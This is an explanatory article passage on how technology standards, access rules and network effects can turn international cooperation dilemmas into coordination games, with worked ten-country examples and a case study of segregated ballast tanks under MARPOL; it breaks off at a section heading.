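# Technology standards that turn cooperation dilemmas into coordination games

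## Cooperation dilemmas and coordination games

Countries share many problems that none can solve alone. Each would gain if all cut a pollutant or fished less, but each would rather leave the effort to the others. Countries can negotiate a treaty to limit what they do, but there is no world government to make them join or comply. Beginning in the late 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett argued that some treaties avoid this problem by changing countries' incentives. Once enough countries have adopted a certain kind of equipment, or a rule about whom they trade with, the rest do better by adopting it too, without being forced. His two main cases are oil tankers and the ozone layer. Economists have since looked for ways to apply the method to climate change. A similar question for AI is whether common standards for chips and data centers could sustain an agreed limit on the most capable systems.

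In economics, a game is a situation where what each party gets depends on what the others choose. The argument rests on the difference between two kinds of game. In a cooperation dilemma, every party gains if all restrain themselves, but each does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do. The two-player version is the prisoners' dilemma. In a coordination game, each party does best by doing what enough of the others do.

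### A dilemma among ten countries

In a simple example, ten identical countries each choose whether to act, say by fitting their ships with cleaner equipment. Acting costs a country 10 units of welfare and gives every country, including itself, 3.5. One country's action therefore brings the ten countries together 35 for a cost of 10, but the country that acts gets back only 3.5, a net loss of 6.5.

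A country does better by 6.5 if it abstains, however many of the others act. If none of the other nine acts, it gets −6.5 by acting and 0 by abstaining. If all nine act, it gets 35 minus 10, or 25, by acting and 31.5 from their efforts by abstaining. So all ten abstain and get nothing, although each would have got 25 if all had acted.

Schelling (1973) introduced a diagram for such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The horizontal axis shows how many others act, and two lines show the payoffs from acting and from abstaining. For the ten countries, both lines rise by 3.5 with each additional country that acts, since everyone benefits from everyone else's effort. The abstaining line is always 6.5 higher, so the lines never cross and no country's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

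In symbols, each of *N* countries can take an action that costs it *c* and gives every country a benefit of *b*. If *k* other countries act, a country gets *b*(*k* + 1) − *c* if it acts and *bk* if it abstains. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, use this form with the condition that *bN* > *c* > *b*, which means that an action's cost is less than its benefit to the group but more than its benefit to the country that acts. Here, the values are 35 > 10 > 3.5.

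A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium among the ten countries is for all of them to abstain. If all ten act, any one of them could gain 6.5 by stopping, so that is not an equilibrium.

### Agreements without an enforcer

Within a country, people facing a cooperation dilemma can sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a 1999 article in a Duke University law journal, Barrett starts from the premise that states have no such court. They join treaties voluntarily and can leave with due notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to comply and to stay in without a higher authority compelling it.

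Even in a dilemma such agreements exist, but they tend to be small. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which extends the theory from pollution to infectious disease, explains that members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which penalizes leaving. In the ten-country example, suppose that treaty members decide jointly whether to act. If three members act, each gets 10.5 at a cost of 10, a gain of 0.5. If one quits, the other two stop acting because they would each get only 7 for a cost of 10. The quitter's gain then falls from 0.5 to 0, so no member has a reason to quit. With four members, each would gain 4, but if one quit, the other three would keep acting because they would still gain 0.5 each. The quitter would get 10.5 without acting, so the fourth member leaves. The treaty settles at three members and produces a total gain of 75 for the world, compared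 with 250 under full cooperation.

Barrett finds that when three or more players can renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation, even if they interact repeatedly. The folk theorems of game theory show that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation in a repeated dilemma by threatening to retaliate. But Barrett argues that these theorems assume the players cannot renegotiate, and in practice countries do. If all ten countries act and one then stops, the other nine still get 21.5 each. They would each fall to 0 if they carried out a threat to stop as well, so they have every reason to forgive the offender and talk. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest to get where it would bring the most benefit, because only severe penalties would deter free riding there, and severe penalties hurt the countries that impose them.

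### When the lines cross

Now suppose the countries adopt an access rule, which shuts those outside an agreement or standard out of a port, market or supply. Each country that acts also closes its ports to the ships of countries that abstain, and each closure lowers an abstainer's payoff by 1. To keep the sums simple, we make the generous assumption that closing ports doesn't lower the closing country's own payoff. An abstainer still gets 3.5 from each country that acts but loses 1 to that country's closed ports, leaving 2.5. The payoff from acting is the same as before.

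| Others who act | Payoff from acting | Payoff from abstaining, open ports | Payoff from abstaining, closed ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 21 | 15 |
| 7 | 18 | 24.5 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 25 | 31.5 | 22.5 |

With closed ports, the abstaining line climbs more slowly than the acting line, and the two cross at 6.5 other adopters. This is the tipping point, above which adopting gives a higher payoff than not adopting. When six others adopt, abstaining gives 15 and adopting gives 14.5. When seven do, abstaining gives 17.5 and adopting gives 18.

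The game now has two Nash equilibria. General abstention is still one, because a country that starts alone gets −6.5. General action has become one too, because a country that stops while the others continue falls from 25 to 22.5. Schelling noticed that people can remain stuck at the worse of two such equilibria, each waiting for the others to switch. This problem is much easier to solve than a dilemma, because people need only an organized switch, or sometimes just the shared expectation of one, and afterwards nobody has a reason to go back. In a dilemma, Schelling thought they needed coercion, an enforceable contract or some other device that ties each party's choice to everyone else's, and that need continues after everyone has begun to act.

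An access rule does not automatically produce a coordination game. If each closed port reduced an abstainer's payoff by only 0.5, the payoff lines for joining and abstaining would cross when thirteen other countries had joined, but in a world of ten, each country has only nine others. The ten would still be in a dilemma, whereas fifteen countries with the same payoffs would be in a coordination game. Schelling concluded more generally that a dilemma can be a coordination game with too few people to reach the crossing point. He did not think this was true of every dilemma. Parallel lines, like those of the ten countries with open ports, never cross however many join.

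Closed ports are one way to tilt the lines. Another is a network effect, in which a technology becomes more valuable or less costly for each user as more others use it. If the effect is strong enough, every country does better by adopting the technology once a critical group has done so, even with all ports open. Negotiators therefore have a reason to consider a technology standard, which prescribes equipment or design rather than limiting results such as emissions or discharges. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a limit on emissions alone leaves the dilemma unchanged.

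However, a prescribed technology is rarely the cheapest way to reach an environmental goal. Suppose the standard equipment costs each of the ten countries 12, where a country free to choose its own method would have spent 10. If all ten act, each then gains 23 instead of 25. If each closed port costs an abstainer 1, the tipping point also rises from 6.5 to 8.5, so a country would act only if it expected all nine others to act. Negotiators who choose a standard give up some of the possible gain for an outcome that can last, and an expensive standard also makes that outcome harder to reach.

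### The best outcome and the safest one

In the earlier example with cheaper equipment and a tipping point of 6.5, every country prefers the outcome where all act, with a payoff of 25, to the one where none do, with a payoff of 0. Game theorists call the first outcome payoff dominant, meaning that it is an equilibrium that gives every party at least as much as any other equilibrium. The countries may still not reach it, because each has to choose before it knows what the others will do, and a country that acts nearly alone does badly.

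The other notion, risk dominance, identifies the equilibrium that is safer when the others are unpredictable. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both terms. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a rough test, which is to treat everything the others might do as equally likely and find the best choice on that assumption. A country that does this expects an average of 4.5 of the nine others to act, so acting brings it 9.25 and abstaining 11.25. General abstention is therefore risk dominant, although general action is payoff dominant. A country would prefer to act only if it thought each of the others more than 72 percent likely to do so.

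A tougher access rule can close this gap. If each closed port lowers an abstainer's payoff by 2, the tipping point falls to 3.25. A country with no idea what to expect now gets 9.25 from acting and 6.75 from abstaining, so the best outcome is also the safest.

Theory gives a reason to expect players to drift towards the safe choice. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games in which each player gets a slightly noisy estimate of the true payoffs. A player whose estimate makes acting look hopeless will abstain whatever the other does. A player with a slightly better estimate must allow for the chance that the other's estimate is hopeless, and so abstains too, and the same reasoning extends to progressively better estimates. A similar chain runs the other way, starting from players whose estimates are so good that they would act regardless. As the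 noise approaches zero, the two chains meet, and only the risk-dominant outcome survives. The proof covers two players with two choices each, so it suggests a risk for ten states but doesn't establish what they would do.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. Some groups voted every five rounds on whether to play a dilemma or a coordination game. In the harder of two versions, full contribution earned each player 8 tokens a round in the coordination game, compared with 10 in the dilemma, and holding back was the risk-dominant choice in the coordination game. Contributions in the dilemma started at 62 percent and fell to 5 percent by the twentieth round. The groups that switched to the coordination game all ended up contributing in full and earned more. Even so, ten of the twenty groups never tried it and kept playing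 the dilemma for its higher payoff of 10 tokens, which they could not sustain.

That result is encouraging for coordination, with or without risk, but these groups had voted in public, and a vote for the coordination game signals fairly clearly that the voter means to contribute. When twenty other groups played the same game before any vote, five failed to reach the good outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg cautiously attribute this to the missing signal. Those five groups never chose the coordination game when they later had the chance. States are more like the voting groups because they negotiate openly before they commit themselves, though they have far more at stake than a student with a few tokens. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) are guarded about treaties that tie trade to a benefit all countries share, because at best the tie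 creates a coordination game, and the parties cannot rely on reaching the better equilibrium.

### Telling the two games apart

In later lecture slides, Barrett describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and asks why negotiators do not use it for what it does well. His 1999 article, however, warns against seeing coordination games everywhere. He accepts other writers' observation that many international problems resemble coordination games, which states can manage without an enforcer, but rejects the inference that cooperation is therefore not much of a challenge. Some problems, including overfishing of migratory tuna and climate change, share the essential features of the prisoners' dilemma, and calling them coordination games does not change what a country gains by free riding.

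He also distinguishes coordination games by how a country responds to the others. In a coordination game, more action by others makes a country more willing to act. A country's best choice also depends on what the others do in some richer versions of the dilemma, but there the effect can run the other way. If each extra ton of pollution does more harm than the last, a country will want to clean up less as the others clean up more, and it still free rides.

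Researchers can mistake a prisoners' dilemma for a coordination game, but they can also make the opposite mistake. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal 1985) criticizes scholars of international politics for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only model of collective action, when some cooperation problems have very different properties. Which game countries are in depends on their payoffs, so researchers have to find out what those are.

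General abstention is an equilibrium of both games, so observing it does not reveal which one the parties are playing. For example, one of Schelling's hockey players told *Newsweek* in 1969 that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. If the players minded only being the odd one out, a single season's rule might have been enough to change the habit for good. But many also believed that a helmet put its wearer at a disadvantage, and if that was true whatever the others wore, the league would have to keep enforcing the rule. A better test is to imagine that everyone already acts and ask what one party would gain by stopping. In the ten-country example, a country that stops gains 6.5 with open ports and loses 2.5 with closed ones. This test needs care with real treaties, because joining a treaty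 can be a coordination game while the effort its members owe one another remains a cooperation dilemma.

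## When each adopter lowers the cost for the next

A network effect makes a standard more attractive as more parties adopt it, so nobody has to penalize those who stay outside, as port closures do. A hydrogen car is more useful where there are more hydrogen filling stations, and companies build more stations where there are more cars. Factories that capture their carbon dioxide can share a pipeline to an underground store, so each pays less as more of them connect. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, expect network effects in both cases.

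Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, modelled a treaty on a technology of this kind. In the version that Narita and Wagner set out, each of *N* countries chooses between conventional ways of reducing pollution and a "breakthrough" technology that ends its pollution altogether. Each adoption gives every country a benefit of *b*. A country that adopts alone pays *c*, and every other adopter takes *c*/*N* off that cost. Leaving conventional methods aside for now, a country that expects *k* others to adopt gets

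*b*(*k* + 1) − (*c*/*N*)(*N* − *k*) if it adopts, and

*bk* if it does not.

Adopting is better when the extra benefit to the country itself, *b*, is greater than the cost that remains, (*c*/*N*)(*N* − *k*). The two are equal at the tipping point,

*k* = *N*(1 − *b*/*c*).

In the earlier ten-country example, *b* is 3.5 and *c* is 10, so the tipping point is 10 × (1 − 0.35), or 6.5. A country therefore does better by adopting once seven others have.

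| Others who adopt | Cost of adopting | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from not adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 20.5 | 21 |
| 7 | 3 | 25 | 24.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 34 | 31.5 |

These countries have the same incentives as they had with closed ports. The gain or loss from adopting is the same in every row, and so is the tipping point. But closed ports worked by hurting the countries outside, and left each country with 25 once all had acted. Here the saving goes to the adopters, and each country ends up with 34 once all have adopted. The good outcome is no safer than before, because a country that adopts alone still loses 6.5.

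### What the last country pays

Whether there is a tipping point depends on the last country to decide. Suppose the other nine have adopted. The tenth benefits from their efforts whether or not it adopts, so it compares only the extra benefit it gets from adopting with the cost. The benefit is 3.5 and the cost is now 1, so it adopts. In general, a tipping point requires that each country's own benefit from adopting be worth the cost when all the others have adopted.

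Barrett's formula makes this condition look easy to meet because it assumes that the cost falls all the way from *c* to *c*/*N*. Any technology that the countries would jointly want at its starting price then meets the condition. Real network effects may be weaker. If each adopter lowered the cost by only 0.5, the tenth country would have to pay 5.5 for a benefit of 3.5. It would stay out, and so would the rest. Universal adoption would give each country 29.5, but any one of them could get 31.5 by dropping out, so this is still a cooperation dilemma. To turn it into a coordination game, the cost has to fall by more than 65 percent between the first country and the last, from 10 to below 3.5.

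Conventional methods of cutting pollution raise the tipping point further. A country that keeps using them cuts pollution as far as is in its own interest, and it gives up the net gain from those cuts when it adopts the new technology. If that gain is 1, the tipping point in the example rises from 6.5 to 7.5. If it is more than 2.5, no country adopts even when the other nine have.

### Technologies without a network effect

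Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, report Barrett's finding that such a focus does not help, except for technologies with increasing returns, where the cost to each user falls as more countries adopt.

A technology leaves the dilemma as it was if its cost does not fall as more countries adopt it. If it costs each country 10 however many adopt, a treaty among the ten countries still settles at three members. A more expensive technology can support a larger treaty, because more members must adopt it before the group benefits, but there is less to gain. At a cost of 30, nine countries would join and each would gain 1.5. Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, found the same pattern for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at a high and constant cost. In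 one of his simulations, 80 of 100 countries join a treaty to use them. Each member gains 5, while each of the 20 countries outside gains 800 and pays nothing.

Hoel and de Zeeuw think Barrett's conclusion is too pessimistic. Barrett assumed that a fixed amount of research produces a technology with a fixed adoption cost. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, the cost falls as countries spend more on research, and countries decide whether to join a coalition before anyone pays for the research. Enough research lowers the cost of adoption to what adoption is worth to a single country, and every country then adopts without a treaty.

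Countries may even pay for that much research without a treaty. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's numerical example, there are 20 countries, each adoption is worth 1 to every country, and adopting costs 225 divided by the total spent on research. The countries therefore have to spend 225 on research to lower the cost of adoption to 1, at which point each will adopt in its own interest. If they split the research spending equally, each pays 11.25 for research and 1 for adoption, receives benefits worth 20, and gains 7.75 overall. No country wants to withhold its share, because the total would then fall short and nobody would adopt.

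This outcome wastes money. The countries would do best by spending only 67 on research and all adopting at a higher cost, which would give each a net gain of 13.29. A coalition of 16 countries achieves part of this benefit. It spends 60 on research, and each member gains 8.5. The four outsiders do not adopt, because adoption costs 3.75 and is worth only 1 to each of them, but each gains 16 from the members' adoption.

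Members stay because leaving would make them worse off. If one left, the remaining 15 would get only 7.25 each by carrying on, so they would dissolve the coalition and go back to sharing the larger research bill. The country that left would then get 7.75 instead of 8.5. This 16-member treaty is much larger than the usual theory predicts, and it needs no network effect.

However, the result depends on what countries expect to happen if a treaty breaks down. Hoel and de Zeeuw acknowledge that without a treaty there is also an equilibrium in which nobody pays for research and everyone gets nothing. If countries expected that outcome, the only stable coalition would have ten members, each gaining 0.51. The result therefore requires countries to trust that they would still coordinate on a large research budget after a treaty failed. That might be reasonable for a modest research program that several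 governments already want, but it is a strong assumption for an expensive one.

### Replacing one technology with another

Barrett later modelled how countries might replace a polluting technology throughout an industry such as shipping or aluminium smelting. In the 2022 presentation *Getting to Zero*, Barrett calls the existing technology A and its replacement B.

Countries can reduce the emissions from technology A by taxing carbon. Each equal increase in the tax shrinks emissions by the same proportion, so each further cut costs more than the last and emissions never reach zero. A country acting alone would set the tax equal to the damage that a ton of emissions does to that country. Under full cooperation, the tax would cover the damage to all *N* countries, so among identical countries it would be *N* times as high. Suppose each of ten identical countries acting alone would reduce its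 emissions to 95 percent of their original level. Under full cooperation, each would reduce them to 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, of that level. The gap between these outcomes is the usual cooperation dilemma, and even full cooperation leaves most of the emissions in place.

Technology B produces no emissions, but it has not been improved for as long as A and is expensive for the first countries to use it. Barrett mentions an estimate that Norway's promotion of electric cars cost about €1,370 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The cost of B falls with each country that switches. If it falls far enough, switching becomes a coordination game. Otherwise, it remains a cooperation dilemma.

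Barrett then adds a treaty in three stages. First, each country decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to switch, and finally each non-member decides for itself. Working backwards, he finds that non-members will switch if enough members have switched to reach the tipping point. The members therefore switch when there are enough of them, and all countries join.

In the ten-country example, seven members would be enough to bring in the other three. But a smaller treaty could prevent the larger one from forming. Three members deciding together would each gain 2.5 by switching, even if no other country did. If the countries outside then expected one another to hold back, a fourth would get 7 by joining and 10.5 by staying out, so the treaty would remain at three members.

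Negotiators can avoid this by having the treaty take effect only when seven countries have joined. Joining then costs nothing until there are enough members, and the seventh country raises its own payoff from 0 to 34 by signing. Hoel and de Zeeuw mention earlier work on minimum participation rules for ordinary emission treaties, where the rules stop members from leaving one by one. For a technology with a network effect, such a rule also removes most of the risk of going first, but it cannot create a tipping point where there is none.

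### A stable standard that is not the best one

In one case in Barrett's model, switching to B is better than what countries would achieve separately, but worse than what they could achieve by cooperating fully while using A. Countries that consider only the second comparison will reject the standard in favor of full cooperation, which they cannot sustain.

A falling cost for B cannot by itself make an inferior standard last. In the ten-country example, the last country will adopt B only if it costs less than 3.5 by then, while cleaning up with A costs 10, so any stable switch to B is better than full cooperation with A. An inferior standard can last only if staying with A gets worse as others leave, as it would for drivers of petrol cars if filling stations closed. Barrett's model allows for this because A can also have increasing returns.

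Suppose B costs 12 however many countries use it, and each country that switches lowers the payoff of those still using A by 1. The calculation is then the same as for the expensive equipment with closed ports, so the standard holds once all ten countries have switched, although it leaves each with 23 instead of 25. When a technology loses users, the effect on those who remain can be much like that of an access rule, without any government having to impose one.

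Countries might not accept such a standard. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students who could leave a dilemma with an unstable payoff of 10 for a coordination game with a stable payoff of 8 often stayed in the dilemma. In a second version, where the coordination game also offered 10, all the groups switched quickly. The groups that never switched in the first version had cooperated better than the others in the dilemma. Their early success made them less likely to leave a game in which they ended up earning less. Governments that have made modest progress for a few years under an emissions treaty might make the same mistake.

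### Research that changes the game

Research can lower the cost of B before anyone adopts it. According to Barrett, the lower cost might not change what countries do, might lower an existing tipping point, or might turn a dilemma into a coordination game.

The weaker network effect from the earlier example illustrates all three. Each adopter takes 0.5 off a starting cost of 10, so the tenth country would pay 5.5 for a benefit of 3.5, and nobody adopts. If research reduces the starting cost to 9, the tenth country would pay 4.5, and still nobody adopts. If research reduces it to 7, the tenth country would pay only 2.5, so general adoption becomes an equilibrium, with a tipping point of 7 adopters. A further reduction to 5 would lower the tipping point to 3. If the starting cost fell below 3.5, every country would adopt whatever the others did, and a treaty on adoption would be unnecessary.

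The value of research therefore jumps at certain points. In the example, the first reduction from 10 to 9 is useless unless more research follows, while the further reduction to 7 means each country could gain 32.5. A government that judged the program by its early effect on adoption would probably cancel it.

Someone still has to fund the program that lowers the cost of adoption. If lowering that cost to 7 is certain to lead to universal adoption, the ten countries together would be willing to pay up to 325 for the program, and one country alone up to 32.5. A program costing less than 32.5 needs no cooperation, because a single country would fund it for its own benefit. One costing between 32.5 and 325 needs several countries to share the cost. Barrett's calculation also assumes that adoption will follow. Without that assumption, countries should be willing to pay less, because they might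 fund the program and still fail to coordinate on adoption.

Sharing the cost of a research program is easier than sharing the burden of emission cuts if the program has a fixed budget that is only just enough. Each contributor then knows that the project fails without its share, as Hoel and de Zeeuw explain. This condition is harder to meet when nobody knows how much research will be enough, as is usually the case. Hoel and de Zeeuw leave uncertainty out of their model and suggest it as a subject for later work.

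Barrett uses solar panels to show how much research can lower a technology's cost. He cites an estimate by Kavlak and colleagues that public and private research accounts for 59 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. By that estimate, research contributed about twice as much as the two effects of wider use combined. Governments that wait for adoption alone to make a technology cheap may wait a long time, particularly at the start, when few have adopted it.

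### Self-fulfilling expectations

In the models so far, countries all decide whether to adopt at one moment. But equipment takes years to replace, and early adopters have to act before they know whether others will follow. Narita and Wagner extended Barrett's 2006 model to see what difference this makes.

The analysis starts with two groups of countries. Frontrunners can adopt at once, while followers have to wait until the next period. Suppose six of the ten countries must make a permanent decision this year, and the other four can adopt only next year. With the original network effect, a frontrunner that adopts along with the other five gets 16 in the first year, compared with 17.5 if it refuses. If the four followers adopt in the second year, it gets 34 that year, compared with 31.5 if it had refused. Over both years, it gains 1 by adopting, without discounting the second year. If the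 followers do not adopt, it loses another 1.5 and ends up 3 worse off than if it had refused.

The followers have a similar problem. With six countries already using the technology, one follower that adopts alone loses 0.5, but if all four adopt together, each gets 34 instead of 21. The frontrunners have to guess whether the followers will adopt together. If they expect the followers to fail, they do not adopt, and the followers then have no reason to try.

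In a longer version, all countries can adopt or abandon the technology at any time, but switching is costly. The cost rises with the number of countries that switch at the same time, because the firms that supply and install the equipment have limited capacity. Countries therefore spread their adoption over several periods, and there are two possible cases. In the first, all countries eventually adopt if the share of adopters starts above the tipping point, and all return to the old technology if it starts below. In the second, there is a range of starting points from which either outcome is possible, and the one that countries widely expect is the one that happens.

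The second case occurs when δ² < 4*c*/*F*, where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future, *c* is again the cost for a lone adopter, and *F* is the cost to each country if all of them switch within a single period. Expectations therefore matter more when countries are patient, switching is cheap, and the network effect is strong. This is awkward for the theory because a strong network effect also creates the tipping point.

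In the ten-country example, if the payoffs are yearly and countries discount them at 5 percent, the starting point alone decides the outcome only if *F* is at least 16,000. The gain from having the technology forever is worth at most about 70 to a country, so with switching that expensive, countries would adopt so slowly that the transition would take more than two centuries. In any transition that people would care about, countries near the tipping point could go either way, depending on their expectations.

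One of the two policy lessons Narita and Wagner draw is to choose a technology that is expensive to switch to or from, since countries that have adopted it are then less likely to go back. The example suggests that this will help negotiators only a little, because switching costs high enough to remove the uncertainty would also stall the transition. Lower switching costs may still narrow the range in which expectations determine the outcome.

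Their other suggestion is to set long-term targets, such as the Paris Agreement's 2-degree limit on warming. Such a target might persuade governments that others will eventually adopt the technology, even though it doesn't oblige any country to cut emissions today. Narita and Wagner note that players in two-person experiments coordinate much better after just talking, and that a fair amount of diplomacy is this kind of talk. They do not test whether a climate target has changed what any government expects. If countries repeatedly miss a target, they could also come to expect failure.

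### Countries that can bring in the rest

Countries also do not all have to move together. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, define a tipping set as a group whose members can make it worthwhile for all the others to change by changing themselves. Any seven of the ten identical countries form such a group.

The group can be smaller when countries differ. If one country's market were so large that its adoption lowered the cost for the others by 5 instead of 1, it would need only two partners. Together the three would lower the cost for the rest from 10 to 3, below the benefit of 3.5. Heal and Kunreuther prove more generally that the smallest tipping set consists of the countries whose adoption benefits the others most.

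A cascade can make the group smaller still. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten players decide whether to join an agreement. A player that joins gets 1 for each other player that has joined. A player that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number, from 0.91 for player one to 9.1 for player ten. At first nobody has joined. If player ten joins, player one follows because it can get 1 instead of 0.91. Player two then joins to get 2 instead of 1.82, and the process continues until all have joined. Only player ten can start the full cascade.

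Player ten can also undo full participation by leaving. Player nine then gets 8 by staying and 8.19 by leaving, so it leaves too, and the rest follow in turn. Heal and Kunreuther describe full participation as an equilibrium in this example, but by their numbers it is not quite one, because player ten gets 9 when everyone has joined and would get 9.1 by leaving. The others would have to pay it a little to stay, which they could easily afford. The player whose participation matters most to the others may be the one with the least to gain, and a treaty may have to include a payment to that player.

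Heal and Kunreuther give three conditions for a treaty to have a tipping set. The cost of joining has to fall as more countries join. The cost of staying out must not fall as membership grows. Once enough countries have joined, staying out has to cost the rest more than joining would. These conditions cover both network effects and access rules, so a treaty can combine the two. A network effect that is too weak by itself might be enough together with a tariff on imports from non-members.

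Their clearest case is the switch to unleaded petrol. The United States switched first and paid to find a replacement for lead and to work out how to adapt car engines. Other countries then had to adapt only their refineries. Japanese and European carmakers already had to build engines for unleaded fuel because they sold so many cars in America. Germany switched before Italy, and since many Germans drove to Italy on holiday, Italian refineries and filling stations began to supply unleaded petrol several years before Italy formally adopted it.

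Heal and Kunreuther admit that nobody has formally studied how much this lowered Italy's costs. The case is also easier than most. Lead from car exhausts does much of its harm near the road, so each country had a strong reason of its own to get rid of it and needed only a lower price. With a pollutant that spreads worldwide, such as carbon dioxide, each country gets only a small part of the benefit of its own cuts, so the price has to fall much further before the last country will act.

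The European Union had adopted a climate policy by 2011 and urged other countries to do the same, but most did not. Heal and Kunreuther infer that the EU alone was not a tipping set, and suggest that it might form one with China, whose factories had helped to make solar panels much cheaper. They could be right about China, but Europe's experience fits a cooperation dilemma equally well. If joining costs a country more than it gains even when all the others have joined, no group of first movers is large enough to make the rest follow.

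## Segregated ballast tanks on oil tankers

An equipment standard for oil tankers led other countries to join, while Europe's climate policy did not. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) includes ocean pollution among its case studies.

An empty tanker needs extra weight to sail safely, so its crew pumps in seawater as ballast. Depending on the weather, the water weighs between a fifth and a half of what the ship can carry. Oil mostly travels one way, from oilfields to refineries, so tankers still make many voyages empty. Stanford GSB (2026) reports on a study of almost 235,000 voyages by nearly 6,000 tankers. The researchers attributed 7 to 16 percent of the empty sailing to each owner planning only for its own fleet.

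Until the 1950s, crews put ballast water into some of the cargo tanks they had just emptied and washed out the others with seawater. About 0.4 percent of the cargo clings to the sides and bottom of the tanks after delivery, which Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts at 400 tons for an average voyage. Captains pumped the mixture of oil and water overboard before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Tankers released a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents did.

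Crude oil drifts a long way, so even oil released far out at sea killed seabirds and washed up on beaches. A country that regulated only its own ships would raise its shipowners' costs and still be polluted by other countries' ships. Mitchell points out that countries with strong shipping interests had little reason to regulate tankers, while those that cared most about the environment had little ability to do so.

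### Limits on discharges

The first treaty to deal with oil pollution at sea was the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954). It banned tankers from releasing oily waste within 50 nautical miles of a coast but left them largely free to do so elsewhere, according to *MARPOL 73/78*, an article by Szepes in a student law review.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, managed the convention from the start. Governments tightened it in 1969, two years after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground near the English Channel and spilled 120,000 tons of crude. IMO's short official history, *MARPOL* (1998), describes the method that the oil industry had devised and that the new rules were based on. The crew pumps the tank washings into one tank, waits for the water to sink below the oil, and pumps the water overboard.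 The next cargo is then loaded on top of the remaining oil.

Under the new limits, a tanker in the open sea could release no more than 60 liters of oil per mile, and no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons instead of 400. The amendment took effect in January 1978, more than eight years after governments adopted it. The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, known as MARPOL, replaced the 1954 convention and kept these limits.

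Only aircraft or patrol ships can catch a captain who discharges too close to the coast or too fast. The limit of 60 liters a mile was also generous, because a tanker could obey it and still release 400 tons of oil in a little under 8,000 miles, which is less than the distance from the Persian Gulf to northern Europe around the Cape.

If a patrol caught a ship breaking the limit per mile, only the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship, could prosecute. Many owners register their ships in countries that collect the fees and have little interest in prosecuting. Szepes cites a Dutch study of North Sea violations, in which flag states properly investigated 17 percent of the cases that other countries reported to them. Only 6 percent ended in a conviction and a fine, and the fines were small.

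The limit for the whole voyage was easier to check. A tanker that arrives at the loading port with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its oil, because a tanker that kept its oil would still have some on board. However, the inspector at that port works for an oil-exporting country, which may have suffered little from the pollution and wants to sell its oil. Szepes mentions that ports may not prosecute because they would have to pay for the case and could lose business if they became known as strict. The discharge limits therefore lacked willing enforcers as well as evidence.

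### Separate tanks

A segregated ballast tank never carries oil, so the water in it stays clean and the crew can pump it out anywhere. On earlier tankers, the separate ballast tanks could hold only about a tenth of the weight the ship could carry. In 1973, MARPOL required large new tankers to have enough segregated ballast tanks that crews would not normally need to put ballast in the cargo tanks.

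In 1978, governments extended the rule to smaller ships and added a second technology, crude oil washing. The crew cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of water, which leaves less oil behind after unloading. The sizes below are in deadweight tonnes, which measure how much a ship can carry.

| Type of ship | Rule of 1973 | Rule of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| New crude oil tankers | Segregated ballast above 70,000 | Segregated ballast and crude oil washing from 20,000 |
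| New tankers for refined products | Segregated ballast above 70,000 | Segregated ballast from 30,000 |
| Existing tankers above 40,000 | No segregated ballast requirement | Segregated ballast or crude oil washing |

For an interim period, some existing tankers could also set aside certain cargo tanks for ballast. The choice mattered to owners because an old ship can carry less oil after converting cargo tanks to ballast. Barker and Allsop of BP Shipping note in *Crude Oil Washing* that the washing option let existing tankers keep their capacity.

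Mitchell puts the equipment cost for a new ship at about $5 million, plus $1,500 per voyage. Careful operation under the discharge limits could save the owner $17,000 per voyage, because the ship would lose less oil. If a tanker makes ten voyages a year for twenty years, the $5 million comes to $25,000 per voyage before interest. The tanks then cost $26,500 per voyage, and an owner who has to install them is $43,500 per voyage worse off than one who could rely on careful operation alone.

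A shipowner would consider $26,500 a lot of money, but it is very little to whoever buys the oil, because on a cargo of 100,000 tons it comes to less than 4 cents a barrel.

Most shipping states objected that discharge limits could protect the sea as well as the tanks at a lower cost. They were right, provided captains obeyed the limits. Mitchell thinks full compliance would have ended almost all oil pollution from tankers. The tanks are therefore a real-world case of the expensive standard in the earlier ten-country example.

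Shipping states still agreed twice to require the tanks. In 1973 the world already had enough tankers for about another decade, so a rule for new ships would cost owners little for some time. In 1978, according to Mitchell, the states accepted the wider rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

### Ten years to take effect

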